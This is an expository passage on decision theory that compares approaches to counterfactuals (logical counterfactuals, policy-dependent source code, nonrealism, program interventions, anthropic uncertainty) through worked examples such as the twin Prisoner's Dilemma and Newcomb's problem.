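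He also sketched how this mistake could persist. His example is a series of programs with built-in exceptions, where program N goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs offer far higher rewards than the real one, then by about N = 10 there is a program in one of those worlds. An agent that has gone left 90 percent of the time would go right again, hoping to be that program, so it could never learn to go left much more often than that. Demski admitted that he was being "fast and loose" about how such an agent would reason.

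Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require an even stranger supposition, that a program which reliably picks the better path picks the worse one. She found it easier to imagine that an agent that goes right has other goals or is not an optimiser. She conceded that an unusual choice would then be evidence about the process that produced the agent, much as chewing gum is evidence of a gene. She expected her account to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still thought his problem would defeat it.

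Taylor argued that policy-dependent source code has a better chance of becoming a finished theory because it avoids logical incoherence, though she didn't claim to have finished it. She later moved back towards her previous view, partly because policy-dependent source code requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of a single one.

### Suppositions that describe no fact

Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it receives. Before acting, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can suppose each one in turn, work out what it implies, and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. These suppositions are tools for making the decision and have no further meaning. Slepnev's proof-searching agents already work this way.

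In *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, Taylor applies this method to the twins. The agent believes that it runs on a computer, C1, and that a second computer, C2, has the same initial state, follows the same dynamics and receives the same observations. The agent gets 10 if C2 cooperates, plus 1 if C1 defects. It reasons as follows:

1. If I cooperate, C1 cooperates, because I run on C1.
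2. If C1 cooperates, C2 does too, because identical machines with identical inputs behave identically.
3. So if I cooperate, I get 10. By the same reasoning, if I defect, I get 1.

The agent cooperates, and the link between the two moves follows from falsifiable beliefs about the machines, without anyone having to add it. Taylor considers this clearer than timeless decision theory, because it is hard to say what it means to intervene on a logical fact.

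A causal theorist would accept all three lines and still defect. The causal theorist asks what would happen if C1's action changed while C2, a separate machine, stayed the same, and a nonrealist denies that this question has an answer. Acausal dependence therefore enters when the agent decides to act on ordinary implications. A reader observed that the results looked just like those of evidential decision theory, and Taylor agreed that the two are very similar.

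Under nonrealism, an observer who has already run the program can't use ordinary implications to say whether the agent chose well. Once the observer knows that the agent cooperated, every implication that begins "if it defected" is true, including "if it defected, it got a million". Taylor calls this a problem of global accounting, and it was her main reason for trying policy-dependent source code.

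The agent can also disagree with its earlier self. Taylor's example is counterfactual mugging, the coin game that Dai used to illustrate his updateless theory. In her version, the agent is asked to pay $10 if the coin lands heads, and it gets $1 million on tails if it was predicted to pay on heads. Before the toss, the agent would agree to pay, because this gains it $499,995 on average. Once it has seen heads, paying implies only the loss of $10, so it refuses.

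Ordinary implication also exposes the agent to spurious counterfactuals. Taylor would use the chicken rule against them, though she accepts that this leaves the agent unable to solve Troll Bridge. Demski would replace implication with conditional probabilities that are taken as basic rather than defined as ratios of other probabilities. An agent could then have definite expectations about an action it is certain not to take, and Demski claims this would solve both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. In the twin dilemma, such an agent cooperates if it expects its twin to defect whenever it defects itself. But a ratio no longer determines that expectation, so the agent's designer may have to supply it.

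### Editing a program and running it again

We can also find out what would happen if a program did something different by changing the program and running it. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, defines an intervention as a procedure that turns one program into another, which sets chosen variables to chosen values at the start and prevents any later instruction from changing them. The output is a fact about the new program, so we don't have to suppose that the original returned something else.

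In one of Icard's examples, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each is willing to help him, but not if the other is already doing so:

```
if trouble and not cam_goes then bea_intends := true
if trouble and not bea_goes then cam_intends := true
bea_goes := bea_intends
cam_goes := cam_intends
```

Every variable starts as false. If we hold `trouble` at true and run the program, both neighbours go. If we also hold `bea_goes` at true, the second line no longer applies, and Cam stays at home. So both neighbours would go if Alf were in trouble, yet Cam would not go if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going. The usual logics of counterfactuals don't allow this combination, because they describe a final state, not the steps that lead to it.

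Here is a program for the twin dilemma:

```
policy := "C"
move1 := policy
move2 := policy
```

The first player's payoffs depend on which variable we edit:

| Variable held fixed | Payoff if set to C | Payoff if set to D | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move1` | 2 | 3 | defect |
| `policy` | 2 | 1 | cooperate |

Icard's definition gives an exact answer in both rows but no reason to prefer one row to the other. The same choice arises in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, where changing how the shared source code compiles can affect one twin or both. They mention that one could also treat each twin's policy as a cause of the other's, but they model the problem from a single agent's viewpoint.

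The result also depends on how the program is written. If the last two lines set each move directly to "C", the actual moves are the same, but no edit to a single variable changes both. Cooperation therefore follows only because someone chose to include a shared variable and then to edit it. A commenter on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* saw this kind of choice as design freedom. That is a good answer for an engineer who already knows what the machine should do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the twins should cooperate.

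We also can't always determine the causal connections from the code. Icard counts one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first, while holding all the others fixed, can change the final value of the second. A search through possible edits will eventually find such a connection if there is one, but no program can always confirm that there is none. For example, a program could run another program on the first variable and store the result in the second. The two variables are then connected unless the other program gives the same result for every input, and whether it does is undecidable in general.

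When a program uses chance, we have to decide what to keep from the actual run when we ask what would have happened otherwise. Icard describes a race in which a tortoise starts at position 1 and moves one step each turn. A hare starts at 0 and has a 1/4 chance each turn of jumping between one and seven steps. In one run, the hare jumps one step on the first turn, none on the second and three on the third, drawing level at position 4. To ask what would have happened without the first jump, we hold the hare at 0 after the first turn, keep the other random results, and run the program again. After three turns, the hare is now at 3 and the tortoise at 4. The tortoise moves to 5 on the next turn, so the hare must jump at least two steps to draw level, which has a probability of 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

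### Changing an act or changing how people decide

The 2026 paper *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* defends ordinary interventions by distinguishing two that people often confuse. In Newcomb's problem, intervening on an agent's act doesn't change the prediction, but intervening on the agent's decision theory might. The paper therefore evaluates a theory by how much people would earn on average if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it, perhaps through education.

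Suppose everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory, and let Δ be how much this raises the probability that the predictor expects an agent to take both boxes. Each agent then gains $1,000 from the transparent box but loses an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one, so evidential decision theory does better if Δ is more than 0.001.

Predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee such an effect. A predictor might do well by looking only at people's age, sex and education before anyone intervenes. If teaching them a new decision theory changes none of these, Δ is zero, and those who learn to take one box just lose $1,000. This resembles MacAskill's case of the Scots and the English, but here the answer depends on a causal effect that is measurable in principle.

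The paper leaves interacting agents to future work. Its test seems easy to extend to the twins. If the policy-maker gets everyone to follow a theory that makes the twins cooperate, each twin gets 2, whereas a theory that makes them defect gives each 1. But cooperation does better only because the policy-maker changes both twins at once. A causal theorist can agree that the policy-maker should want cooperative twins and still deny that either twin has a reason to cooperate.

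### Not knowing which copy one is

An agent that follows causal decision theory can have a reason to cooperate if it doesn't know which copy it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent. The agent gives equal probability to being the original and being the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in it if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it is the original. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The agent never supposes that both copies act differently, so it doesn't need an impossible premise.

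We can treat the twins the same way. Suppose the agent wants the first player to do well and thinks it is equally likely to be either player. If it is the first player, cooperating lowers that player's payoff by 1. If it is the second, cooperating raises the first player's payoff by 2. Cooperating therefore raises the first player's expected payoff by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a causal agent cooperates.

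This calculation requires the second copy to care about the first player's payoff. In the original dilemma, each copy cares only about its own, so defecting is better by 1 whichever copy the agent is. Caring about the original's money is fairly natural for a simulation inside a predictor, which has no payoff of its own, but a twin does have one. Cooper and colleagues set up their problems with one fixed agent's utility, so for twins much of the cooperation comes directly from this assumption.

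They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even if nobody literally simulates the agent. They argue that whether an agent might be something else ought to depend only on how that thing behaves, and an accurate prediction always matches the agent's choice. This extends the method to predictors who never run the agent's code, but it also brings back the problem of deciding what counts as a copy.

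When the number of copies can vary, the agent needs a rule for dividing its belief among them. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the opaque box at random on heads. The agent could be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the simulation. Generalised thirding assigns each position a probability proportional to the expected number of copies in it, which here is 1/3 each.

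Cooper and colleagues then ask when this kind of uncertainty lets causal decision theory endorse the best policy, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff before the problem begins. A policy counts as endorsed if an agent that expects to follow it sees no gain from a different action. The answer depends on how the other player's probability of cooperating varies with the agent's own:

| The other player's behaviour | Does causal decision theory endorse the best policy? |
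|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | yes |
| Depends on a fixed number of sampled actions of the agent | yes, if the agent thinks it may be one of the samples |
| Varies smoothly with the agent's policy | yes, with suitable weights on each position |
| Varies continuously but not smoothly | only as the limit of a series of approximations |
| Jumps | not always |

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved the result in the first row in 1997. The method in every row takes the relation between the players as an input. Cooper and colleagues take this relation from the agent's beliefs about what its policy reveals about the other player, as an evidential theorist would.

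The best policy passes the theory's test, but other policies can pass too. In the twin dilemma, only cooperating passes. Now suppose a player who cooperates alone gets −2 instead of 0, and an agent that expects both copies to defect considers cooperating. If it is the first player, its payoff would fall by 3, and if it is the second, the first player's payoff would rise by 2, so it defects. Mutual defection therefore passes the test, as does mutual cooperation, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent follows.

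A more complicated example from Cooper and colleagues shows that even the worst policy can pass. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice because a drug makes her forget the first occasion. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

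F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in just this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. Her expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and causal decision theory endorses three policies:

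| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best possible policy and the middle one is the worst. Both pass because a slight change in p makes almost no difference to the payoff at either point, so Dorothea sees no advantage in one action over the other.

The last row of the results table depends on two conditions. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that never occurs. Cooper and colleagues proved that when the other player's behaviour can change discontinuously, there is a problem whose only best policy fails the test under every assignment of beliefs that meets both conditions.

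Even exact twins may fail to cooperate if they can tell themselves apart. If they wear shoes of different colours, for example, an agent that sees that its own shoes are red would normally conclude that it isn't the twin in blue shoes, and would then defect. To preserve cooperation, Cooper and colleagues allow the agent to think that it might be the other twin despite what it sees.
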